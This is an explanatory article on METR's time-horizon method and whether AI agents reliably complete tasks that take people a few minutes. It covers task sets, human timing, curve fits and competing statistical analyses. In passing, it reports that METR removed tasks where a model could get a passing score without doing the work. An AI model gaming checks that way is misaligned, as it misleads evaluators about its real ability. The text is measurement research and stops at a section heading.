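# How reliably AI completes tasks that take people a few minutes

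## The claim of near-perfect success and the objection to it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about thirty people in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. It is best known for a chart of how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a person needs for the same task. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively. METR introduced it in March 2025 in a post titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR wrote that the models of that time had an "almost 100% success rate" on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

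In December 2025, programmers on the forum Hacker News discussed the post in spicypete's thread *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A pseudonymous commenter, iLoveOncall, quoted the first half of the sentence and rejected it. The commenter wrote that anyone could check the contrary, and that even the best models' success rate on tasks of a few minutes in real-world situations is "nowhere near 100%, or even 50%".

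The commenter listed no jobs, gave no count of attempts and named no model, so the 50% is an impression rather than a measurement. (Another participant, twotwotwo, remarked that no individual has tried enough real tasks with enough models to speak with authority.) METR's sentence also described models nine months older than those the commenter had in mind, which sharpens the disagreement. The best models of December were a good deal stronger on METR's own tests than the best of March. If even the December models failed at half the small jobs that people gave them, the March models presumably did no better, and METR's sentence would be badly wrong as a description of ordinary work.

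### What METR wanted to explain

METR gave the four-minute figure as part of an explanation of why models that beat experts on exam-style problems were not much help in automating people's daily work. It said the models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and suggested that the length of the tasks was the reason. Agents, which are models run in a loop with tools such as a command line so that they can act in several steps, seemed to have most of the skills needed for single steps but struggled more to string many steps together. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed some tasks that take experts hours, but in METR's words it "can only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long".

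METR and the commenter agree that the models of 2025 disappointed people in everyday use. METR holds that models are dependable on tasks that take people a few minutes and become less so as tasks get longer, while the commenter holds that they are undependable even on the shortest tasks. If models often fail at three-minute jobs, then length cannot fully explain why high test scores translated so poorly into useful work, and something else about real jobs must also be causing failures.

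### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's central measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper behind the post, sets out a three-step method.

The researchers first assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, ranging from one-step questions that take seconds to projects that take many hours. Skilled professionals, whom METR calls baseliners, then did most of the tasks while being timed. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that a single very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks, the researchers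 had no human timings and used their own estimates.

Next they ran the models as agents on the same tasks, about eight times per task. A program, such as a set of tests, scored each result automatically. Where a task was scored on a scale rather than simply pass or fail, the researchers picked a threshold meant to represent human performance and counted any score that reached it as a success.

In the third step they fitted an S-shaped curve for each agent to predict its chance of success from how long a task takes people. The chance is high for tasks of a few seconds and falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which it reaches 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. In the paper, OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

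A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current figures, explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "Almost 100%" on short tasks is also an average over a particular collection, and a different collection of four-minute tasks could contain many that the same model never gets right.

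The curve also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Four minutes falls within the flat range, so it marks no natural boundary. Within that range, how long a task takes a person does little to predict whether a model will complete it.

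### Where the horizons stand now

Measured horizons have become much longer since the post. In a January revision, METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was the latest model METR had measured when the Hacker News thread appeared.

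After that, METR began to run out of hard tasks. It put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as ones it passes, and Opus 4.6 failed too few to establish an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it noted that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

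On 20 November 2026, METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evidence from tests of public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates. The models did much worse on the judgment tasks. METR asked them to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of the designs useful.

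From about an hour to about a working week in twenty months is a steep rise, even allowing for the change of tasks along the way. The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in the human timings included, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. If the baseliners as a group were too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

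The fitted curve predicts that a model with a horizon of a working week would succeed at a four-minute task very nearly 100% of the time, but that prediction does not settle how models actually perform at that length. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, for which reliable human times are hard to get, and a handful of broken tasks could distort the result. In May 2026, Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". That is a fair complaint about the headline number, but METR's statement about four-minute tasks concerned the high-success end of the curve, where METR did mean something close to reliability.

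### How both statements could be true

The most obvious difference is in the tasks. METR's are self-contained and well specified, with a clear test of success, so that they are fair to both agents and baseliners, while the commenter was talking about "real world situations". In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic and cites METR's own list of how they differ from real ones, which notes, for example, that none involves dealing with other agents and very few penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer task sets for messiness, a count of features that make a task more like ordinary work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks even when length was the same. Short tasks can be messy too. For example, someone changing one line in a large program may first need to find out which of three similar lines the customer meant.

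OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal company data like this to work out the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He arrived at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart to current models are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

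If success falls with length in these companies too, their agents should succeed at four-minute jobs somewhat more than 80% of the time. That is well above the commenter's 50% but well below "almost 100%". The comparison is rough because the agents are most of a year newer than those the commenter knew, and the people who gave them work build such systems professionally.

The two sides may also have different success rates in mind. At 80%, a developer who hands over a dozen small jobs a day will see two or three fail, and could naturally describe that as nowhere near 100%. But an 80% success rate doesn't fit the description "not even 50%", so a loose use of percentages can explain only half of the objection.

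METR's baseliners came to each task without project knowledge, the things that people familiar with a project know and the task description leaves out. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, the people who regularly look after it. A fix that takes a maintainer four minutes might therefore count as a 20- to 72-minute task by METR's measure, and METR never claimed near-perfect success at 72 minutes. This helps defend the March 2025 sentence a good deal, because the best model that month had a 50% horizon of about an hour. It does less to explain failures in December, when the best horizon was above five hours. And if Fithian is right about the flat stretch, a 20-minute task in METR's set is hardly harder for a model than a four-minute one, so counting a fix as 20 minutes instead of four should make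 little difference.

METR counts a task as a success if the result passes an automatic check. Developers usually want code they can keep, so they may count code that runs correctly as a failure if it has to be rewritten before it can be merged. METR acknowledges this difference, and found in follow-up work that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the whole result rather than only what a program can check.

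The last difference is the field of work. The commenter didn't name one but, writing on Hacker News, was probably thinking of software. METR's sentence referred to "tasks" in general, but its evidence came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In a field where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was a hundred times shorter than in METR's tests, the horizon would have been 36 seconds, and a four-minute job would have been much too long for the model.

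## Which short tasks were tested

METR's sentence about tasks under four minutes rested on two collections that have little in common. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) is a set of 66 one-step questions that METR wrote itself and that people answer in about one to thirty seconds. HCAST is a set of 97 tasks in software, machine learning, security and reasoning that starts at about a minute and goes up to 30 hours, so only its easy end matters here. (The remaining seven of the original 170 tasks, from a set called RE-Bench, are research problems of eight hours each.)

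### Questions that take seconds

Kwa and colleagues divide SWAA into five families, three of which are multiple choice. In one, the model picks the file that has a certain property or is worth reading in a given situation. In another, it picks the team that should investigate an alert, and in the third, the action to take on a request. In the code family, the model fills in a single missing word of a program. In the math family, it does simple arithmetic, sometimes presented as a word problem with a software theme.

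One of the file questions is "Which file is most likely to have a password in it?" The choices are credentials.txt, a file of installation notes, a Python script and a Windows launcher. Another question, timed by METR at three seconds, is which of four files is a shell script, and one of the names ends in .sh. For these questions, METR gave the models a simple prompt instead of the agent set-up it used for everything else. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model can find a file, edit it and check the result.

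METR built SWAA to extend its chart back to GPT-2 and GPT-3. It needed easier tasks because GPT-3 completes none of HCAST. Kwa and colleagues argue that SWAA's questions are relevant to software work because longer tasks contain many such small decisions. That is fair, but developers rarely ask an AI to make just one of those decisions.

METR's staff wrote the first 71 questions without running any model on them, and they tuned the prompt on separate material. They then dropped the five questions that more than one baseliner got wrong, which left 66. The filter makes sense for a test, since a question that two specialists fail may well have a disputable answer. But it also removes ambiguous cases, and ambiguity is one of the ways small jobs go wrong in practice. A model that got all 66 right and the five dropped questions wrong would have scored 93% on all 71, so the filter could matter to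 a claim of "almost 100%", but hardly to one of "not even 50%".

Kwa and colleagues report these average success rates on the two sets:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 98% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% |

Random guessing gets about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so GPT-2's 40% is a weak result. But GPT-4 had reached 98% two years before METR's post, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 100%. METR's staff got 236 of 249 timed attempts right, or 95%, the same as GPT-3.5.

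GPT-3.5's 1% average on HCAST is more informative, because it shows that a model can be nearly perfect on one-step questions and still be almost useless as an agent. HCAST's 97 tasks include some that take people many hours, which nobody would expect GPT-3.5 to finish. But they also include tasks that take a few minutes, and with an average of 1%, it can have succeeded at hardly any of those.

Nine months after the paper, its lead author, Thomas Kwa, wrote in a note for METR that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. He thinks this is acceptable because the growth trend is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. A later METR analysis (2026) supports this view, finding that leaving SWAA out changes the measured horizons by less than 10%.

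That defense works for the trend, but not for the claim about short tasks. Since most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes, SWAA must supply more than half of the tasks shorter than that, so the quality and variety of its questions matter directly. When METR averages results, it weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, to limit the influence of near-duplicates. With that weighting, SWAA's 66 questions in five families count as at most about 18 unrelated tasks.

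### Where the minutes begin

HCAST tasks look much more like work. An agent gets instructions ranging from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, often with some files. It acts through a command line and decides when to submit. One of the easiest tasks, which takes a person one minute, is to answer straightforward questions by looking up simple facts on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation that uses the oxDNA package. A developer might hand over a job like that, but it takes too long to be covered by METR's statement.

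A model that acts through code can fail in new ways, even when the question is easy. In another of METR's agent tasks, the model had to use a table of data to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o searched only buildings completed that year, while the later o1-preview interpreted the request as a person would. No SWAA question could have revealed this mistake, because the model made it when translating an everyday phrase into a search.

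METR has few tasks with lengths between those of the two sets, and the jobs of a few minutes that are in dispute fall in this gap. Kwa and colleagues aimed for SWAA tasks of 2 to 15 seconds so that they could measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, while HCAST consists mainly of tasks longer than four minutes. Their histogram of all the task lengths shows the gap, and they write that it limits their ability to measure time horizons in that range.

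Part of the reason is probably how people build benchmarks. Kwa writes in his note that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. The models of 2025 could already do a two-minute lookup.

With so few tasks in the gap, METR's estimate of success at one or two minutes relies on its fitted curve, which runs from questions that take about ten seconds to tasks that take about ten minutes, so the curve's shape matters a good deal. When Nguyen and Fithian refit the data with a more flexible curve, the estimates changed most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

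Success also drops abruptly from the SWAA tasks to the HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues call the fit of their curve fairly good apart from this drop. If success depended only on how long a task takes people, it should fall smoothly. The kind of task probably matters too, since the model picks an answer in SWAA but has to carry out a job with tools in HCAST.

*How to game the METR plot* observed that a straight line seemed to fit the relation between a task's length and the models' average success well only across the SWAA questions. A commenter reran the calculation without those questions. The slope barely changed, with success still falling by seven or eight percentage points each time human time doubled. But R², the share of the variation in success that length accounts for, fell from 0.83 to 0.51.

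One of the people who built SWAA replied that this is to be expected with a narrower range of task lengths. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, even if the trend were real. METR made SWAA to widen the range, and if models had not been better at shorter tasks, adding SWAA would have lowered R². The reply is statistically sound, and the nearly constant slope supports it.

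METR fits its curves on the assumption that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. A commenter in the same discussion fitted a curve without that assumption and estimated the upper limit from the data. The limit came out slightly above 100% with SWAA included and at 70% without it. The commenter thought the second curve looked terrible, and 70% is not the success rate of any particular model, because the data average over all METR's models, including the weak ones. Still, in this averaged data, the evidence for a limit near 100% comes from SWAA's one-step questions rather than from the HCAST results.

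### How METR timed short tasks

METR also measured human time differently in the two sets. For SWAA, its own employees answered the questions in a purpose-built web app. METR's usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much for a question that takes two seconds. The timer started after employees had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer, so it covered only reading and answering the question. They had one try at each multiple-choice question but could keep trying fill-in questions until they got them right or gave up.

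For HCAST, contractors worked in the same environment as the agents and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. Their times included reading the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 of these attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Across all 50 recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port.

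At those rates, the nine-minute oxDNA fix includes about two to seven minutes of actual repair. A developer who mentions a three-minute job probably means three minutes of work, which HCAST would record as 4 to 12 minutes with the same overhead. METR's "less than four minutes" therefore covers a narrower range of jobs than it appears to. The timing may also explain part of the gap in task length between the two sets, because the overhead lengthens HCAST's easy tasks but not SWAA's questions.

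The individual times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Under the same model of the noise, averaging four successful attempts narrows that factor to about 1.65, so a task that METR rates at four minutes might really take anywhere from two and a half to six and a half minutes. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid timed runs for 29% of the 228 tasks in the current set and used an expert's estimate instead. Of these roughly 66 tasks, 26 take eight hours or more, which is most of the tasks that long, and about 40 are shorter.

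Witkin objects that METR bases its results on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its authors' peers. This objection applies most to SWAA, since METR's employees did the timing, but the bias hardly matters there because a question that takes most people six seconds instead of three is still far below four minutes. It matters more for HCAST tasks of three to six minutes, where a faster or slower group of people would move tasks across the four-minute line.

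### What version 1.1 changed

In January 2026 METR replaced the original collection with version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, all from HCAST. METR also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could easily get a passing score without doing the work. Version 1.1 has 157 tasks from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. It still has 66 questions from SWAA, but their share of the collection fell from 39% to 29%.

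METR was mainly concerned with long tasks, and it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Yet the model whose 50% horizon changed most in proportion was an old and weak one, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The horizon of the March 2023 version fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5.

METR switched to new testing software at the same time, but it ran the March version on the old software, so the switch cannot explain that fall. METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the revised tasks and random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. For a model as weak as GPT-4, the result depends heavily on tasks that take people one to ten minutes. The old and new intervals overlap, so the fall may be partly noise. But if the revised tasks account for most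 of it, a horizon of a few minutes depends a good deal on which tasks of that length METR happens to have.

Since then METR has mostly added longer tasks. This is sensible for an organization that wants to know when AI could automate research, but it does little to fill the gap in tasks that take people between 15 seconds and four minutes.

### How close the tasks come to small jobs

According to Kwa and colleagues, tasks that take under a minute measure knowledge relevant to professional software engineering. A task of around ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common open-source package. They estimate that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically valuable projects take about an hour. By this scale, most tasks under four minutes are less than one meaningful step of a project.

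To reword an error message in an existing program, a person has to find the message, check whether anything else depends on its exact text, make the edit and run the tests. SWAA covers pieces of this, such as choosing the right file and supplying a missing word, and the one-minute HCAST tasks cover looking something up and reporting it. Neither covers the whole sequence in someone else's code.

METR's tasks are also tidier than such requests. No SWAA question involves making efficient use of a limited resource, and in nearly all the tasks the environment changes only if the agent changes it. No task in the original collection requires a mouse. METR's raters gave very few short tasks a high messiness score. Outsiders have limited ability to check how realistic the tasks are, because METR keeps most of them private to stop developers from training on them. It has published one of the 66 SWAA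 questions and 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks with their solutions.

METR's shortest tasks are a reasonable, if narrow, sample of the decisions inside small software jobs, but they represent whole jobs poorly. A near-perfect score on them is therefore only weak evidence against the Hacker News commenter's claim. HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes are probably the closest match in METR's data, because without the overhead they involve a few minutes of work on real files. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, did not succeed every time on tasks under 15 minutes.

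## How close to 100% the evidence comes

METR's "almost 100%" could refer to an observed success rate or a fitted one. An observed rate is the share of attempts that a model passed, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on SWAA. A fitted rate comes from METR's curve, which gives a figure for any task length, even where METR has hardly any tasks. For tasks that take people between 15 seconds and four minutes, nearly all precise figures are fitted.

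A model's measured success rate can differ a good deal from the rate its fitted curve gives. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, give or take 15 points. But its fitted 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, and its curve gives about 40% at an hour and a half. METR had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the model failed all of them, which pulled the whole curve down.

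### Reading the curve at four minutes

METR's curve follows this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The exponent β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

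p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a success rate of 80%, the term in brackets is a quarter, so the ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons determines β. For example, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is 1.

METR first put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, and its revised 50% horizon is 60 minutes. A slope of β = 1 fits both figures and predicts a success rate of 1/(1 + 4/60), or 94%, on four-minute tasks. With the same slope, the ends of the 50% horizon's interval, 32 and 106 minutes, give 89% and 96%. The 15-minute figure is probably a little low, because until March 2026 the fit contained a mistaken term that flattened every model's curve and generally lowered the 80% horizons. A longer 80% horizon would raise the 94% slightly.

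METR's March 2025 sentence described all tasks under four minutes. Most of those take people only seconds, and at ten seconds the same curve gives a 99.7% success rate. The sentence does look generous for tasks that take exactly four minutes.

METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 put its 50% horizon at 12 hours and imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio is just over ten, which makes β about 0.6. Four minutes is 1/180 of 12 hours, and (1/180)^β is roughly 0.046, so the predicted success rate on a four-minute task is 1/1.046, or 96%. The second formula puts the 99% horizon at about 19 seconds.

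Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon twelve times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, yet its predicted failure rate at four minutes is only a third lower. Its 99% horizon is shorter than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which is 36 seconds. These results more likely mean that the formula is inaccurate for short tasks than that Opus 4.6 is less reliable on half-minute ones.

### How a few easy failures bend the curve

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, found in its March 2026 note that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these rare failures can distort the fit. He recalculated the horizons for Opus 4.6, counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

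The fit uses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable as a whole. A failure on a task where the curve gave the model a 99.9% chance of success counts against the fit about ten times as much as a failure at even odds. The only way to reduce that penalty is to lower the predictions for easy tasks, and with just two numbers to adjust, the fit does this by making the whole curve shallower.

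A shallower curve starts to drop earlier, which shortens the 80% horizon, but it also drops more slowly and reaches 50% later, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Results on long tasks would normally keep the 50% horizon from moving much, but METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 was close to that limit. Once Barry changed the easy failures to successes, the curve could be steep again, so the 80% horizon got longer and the 50% horizon got shorter. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon shrank substantially in this test.

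The effect on the 99% horizon is far larger. Putting nine hours and a little over two hours into the formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, instead of 19 seconds. A small number of attempts can therefore move the 99% horizon more than tenfold. This result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is 99% reliable at four minutes, because the alteration assumed perfect success on those tasks.

In an earlier note for METR, Kwa called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and described the same weakness. The curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at the tasks it usually fails can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon. He would prefer a more flexible curve but thought METR had too few tasks to fit one.

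Barry tried several other curves. One capped reliability at 99.5% by multiplying every prediction by 0.995, so even the easiest task carried some risk of failure. Research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time inspired the figure, though Barry said he had not considered the exact value carefully. Another curve gave all the models the same slope. To compare the curves, he hid one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions for the hidden tasks. The shared-slope curve predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with a broader set of tests, in which the shared-slope curve beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures.

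### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of the same data, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This could happen if a task consists of many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole.

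This model has only one parameter, the half-life. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15, and the predicted 99% horizon is 51 seconds. The predicted success rate on four-minute tasks is 95%, almost the same as on METR's curve.

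Ord's model and METR's curve give different results for stronger models. With a half-life of 12 hours, Ord's model would give Opus 4.6 a success rate of 99.6% at four minutes and a 99% horizon of ten minutes. But it would also give an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, while METR's curve puts it at 70 minutes. Ord's model therefore overestimates success on tasks much shorter than the half-life.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a re-analysis that let the failure rate change during a task. For every model tested, the best fit had a rate that fell as the task went on. More of the failures then come early, so success on short tasks is worse than a constant rate implies. The re-analysis used a Weibull curve, which fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve but differs from it at the ends. Ord wrote that the Weibull curve gives a 99%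 horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and he concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

For Opus 4.6, the gap between those two curves is smaller than that. The table gives four versions of its curve. The 50% and 80% horizons are stated or implied in Barry's note, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at four minutes | 99% horizon |
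|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 96% | 19 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 11 hours | 68 minutes | 95% | 8 seconds |
| Same slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 98% | 2 minutes |
| Standard curve with no failures under 15 minutes | 9 hours | over 2 hours | 99% | about 4 minutes |

The success rate at four minutes stays between 95% and 99%, while the 99% horizon ranges from eight seconds to four minutes. The shared slope is probably the most trustworthy row, because it predicted hidden tasks best. But that test averaged over tasks of all lengths, so it is weak evidence about four-minute tasks. Still, all of these curves put Opus 4.6 far above the Hacker News commenter's 50% on tasks like METR's.

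The failure rate may also only appear to fall. Ord noted in 2025 that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, mixing them produces a curve that seems to show a falling rate, even when the rate is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when β is 1 or less, METR's curves cannot show whether the decline is real or comes from mixing tasks, however accurate the data. If it comes from mixing, the failures at four minutes are mainly due to a minority of unusually hard tasks, rather than to a risk at the start of every task.

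### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

The sharpest challenge to METR's high-success figures also concerns this spread in difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Moss re-analyzed the results with a Bayesian version of a model from educational testing, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Moss treated AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. The model assumed that a task's difficulty depends partly on how long it takes people and partly on a random amount specific to that task.

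The 80% horizon can mean either the typical horizon or the marginal horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task of that length picked at random. Someone giving a model a new job needs the marginal horizon, since nobody knows in advance whether a job is of average difficulty.

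The marginal horizon is shorter because harder tasks lower the success rate more than easier ones raise it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a typical task. A task two units easier on the model's difficulty scale raises the chance to 97%, a gain of 17 points, while one two units harder lowers it to 35%, a loss of 45 points. The average of the two is 66%. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel out, so the two definitions agree.

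For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. If the marginal estimate is right, METR's statement about short tasks was badly wrong even for METR's own kind of task, because a curve through 80% at 0.8 minutes and 50% at an hour gives a success rate of only about 70% at four minutes.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition than Moss had assumed. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, without estimating what a task of average difficulty would be, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. For the model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, he compared METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes with Moss's figures of 110 minutes (typical) and 5 minutes (marginal). He could not fully explain why the marginal figure was so low.

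Barry agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one and had built a Bayesian model around it. But his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as *high* as METR's. He suspected that the difference came from tasks for which METR has only a rough estimate of the human time. If the estimate is wrong, the task looks unusually hard or easy for its length, and Moss's model treats all of that as real variation in difficulty. Barry measured the spread separately for tasks that baseliners had completed, and used only those tasks to calculate horizons.

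Moss conceded having misdescribed METR's method, but still argues in the post that METR's 80% time horizons are roughly ten times too long. In the discussion, Moss also accepted that the human times need modeling, and that with so little public data on them, the answer would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

Barry's objection is strong. If errors in the recorded times are counted as differences in difficulty, the estimated spread will be too wide and the marginal horizon too short. His March note also suggests that correcting for noisy task lengths would raise METR's 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. So 0.8 minutes is probably much too low. But two competent Bayesian analyses of largely the same data produced one estimate above METR's figure and one below it, so the 80% horizon is much less certain than the 50% one.

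### What measuring 99% would take

METR could avoid the argument over curves by collecting tasks of about four minutes and counting how many a model completes. According to Kwa's January note, measuring 99% reliability directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. METR's present collection falls far short of this.

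The rule of three, a standard statistical result, gives the same figure of 300. If a model's true failure rate is f, the chance that it passes all of n unrelated tasks is (1 − f)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below f, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is about −f, so the lowest threshold f the tester can set is about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 tasks without a failure. If the model fails one task, the number rises to about 475.

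METR's whole collection, with 228 tasks of all lengths, falls short of that. The rule also shows how little a perfect score on SWAA can establish. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all eight attempts at all 66 questions, and those were 528 unrelated trials, its failure rate would almost certainly be below 0.6%. But repeated attempts at one question mostly give the same result, and 66 unrelated questions only rule out a failure rate above about 4.5%. If the questions are equivalent to no more than 18 unrelated ones, as METR's weighting implies, the limit is about 15%. The observed 100% is therefore compatible with a true success rate in the low 90s or even the high 80s on other questions of the same general sort.

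Kwa asks for diverse tasks because three hundred near-copies of an easy task would meet the required number but still miss the type of task the model fails at in actual use.

Faulty tasks are just as serious a problem. If 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key or a broken scoring program, a flawless model scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. Kwa and colleagues made the same point about success rates of 95% and 98%. Keeping faults that rare is hard. The 15 tasks METR dropped in January were 9% of the original collection.

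Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined the remaining failures on older tests that models were supposed to have mastered. On most of the tests, more than half of those failures came from faulty questions or answer keys, so a model scoring 98% on such a test may be failing less than 1% of the time. Faulty tests also hide real failures on easy questions. With the faults removed, most of the models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, still missed a basic question about which noun a pronoun refers to.

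### Failing at random and failing every time

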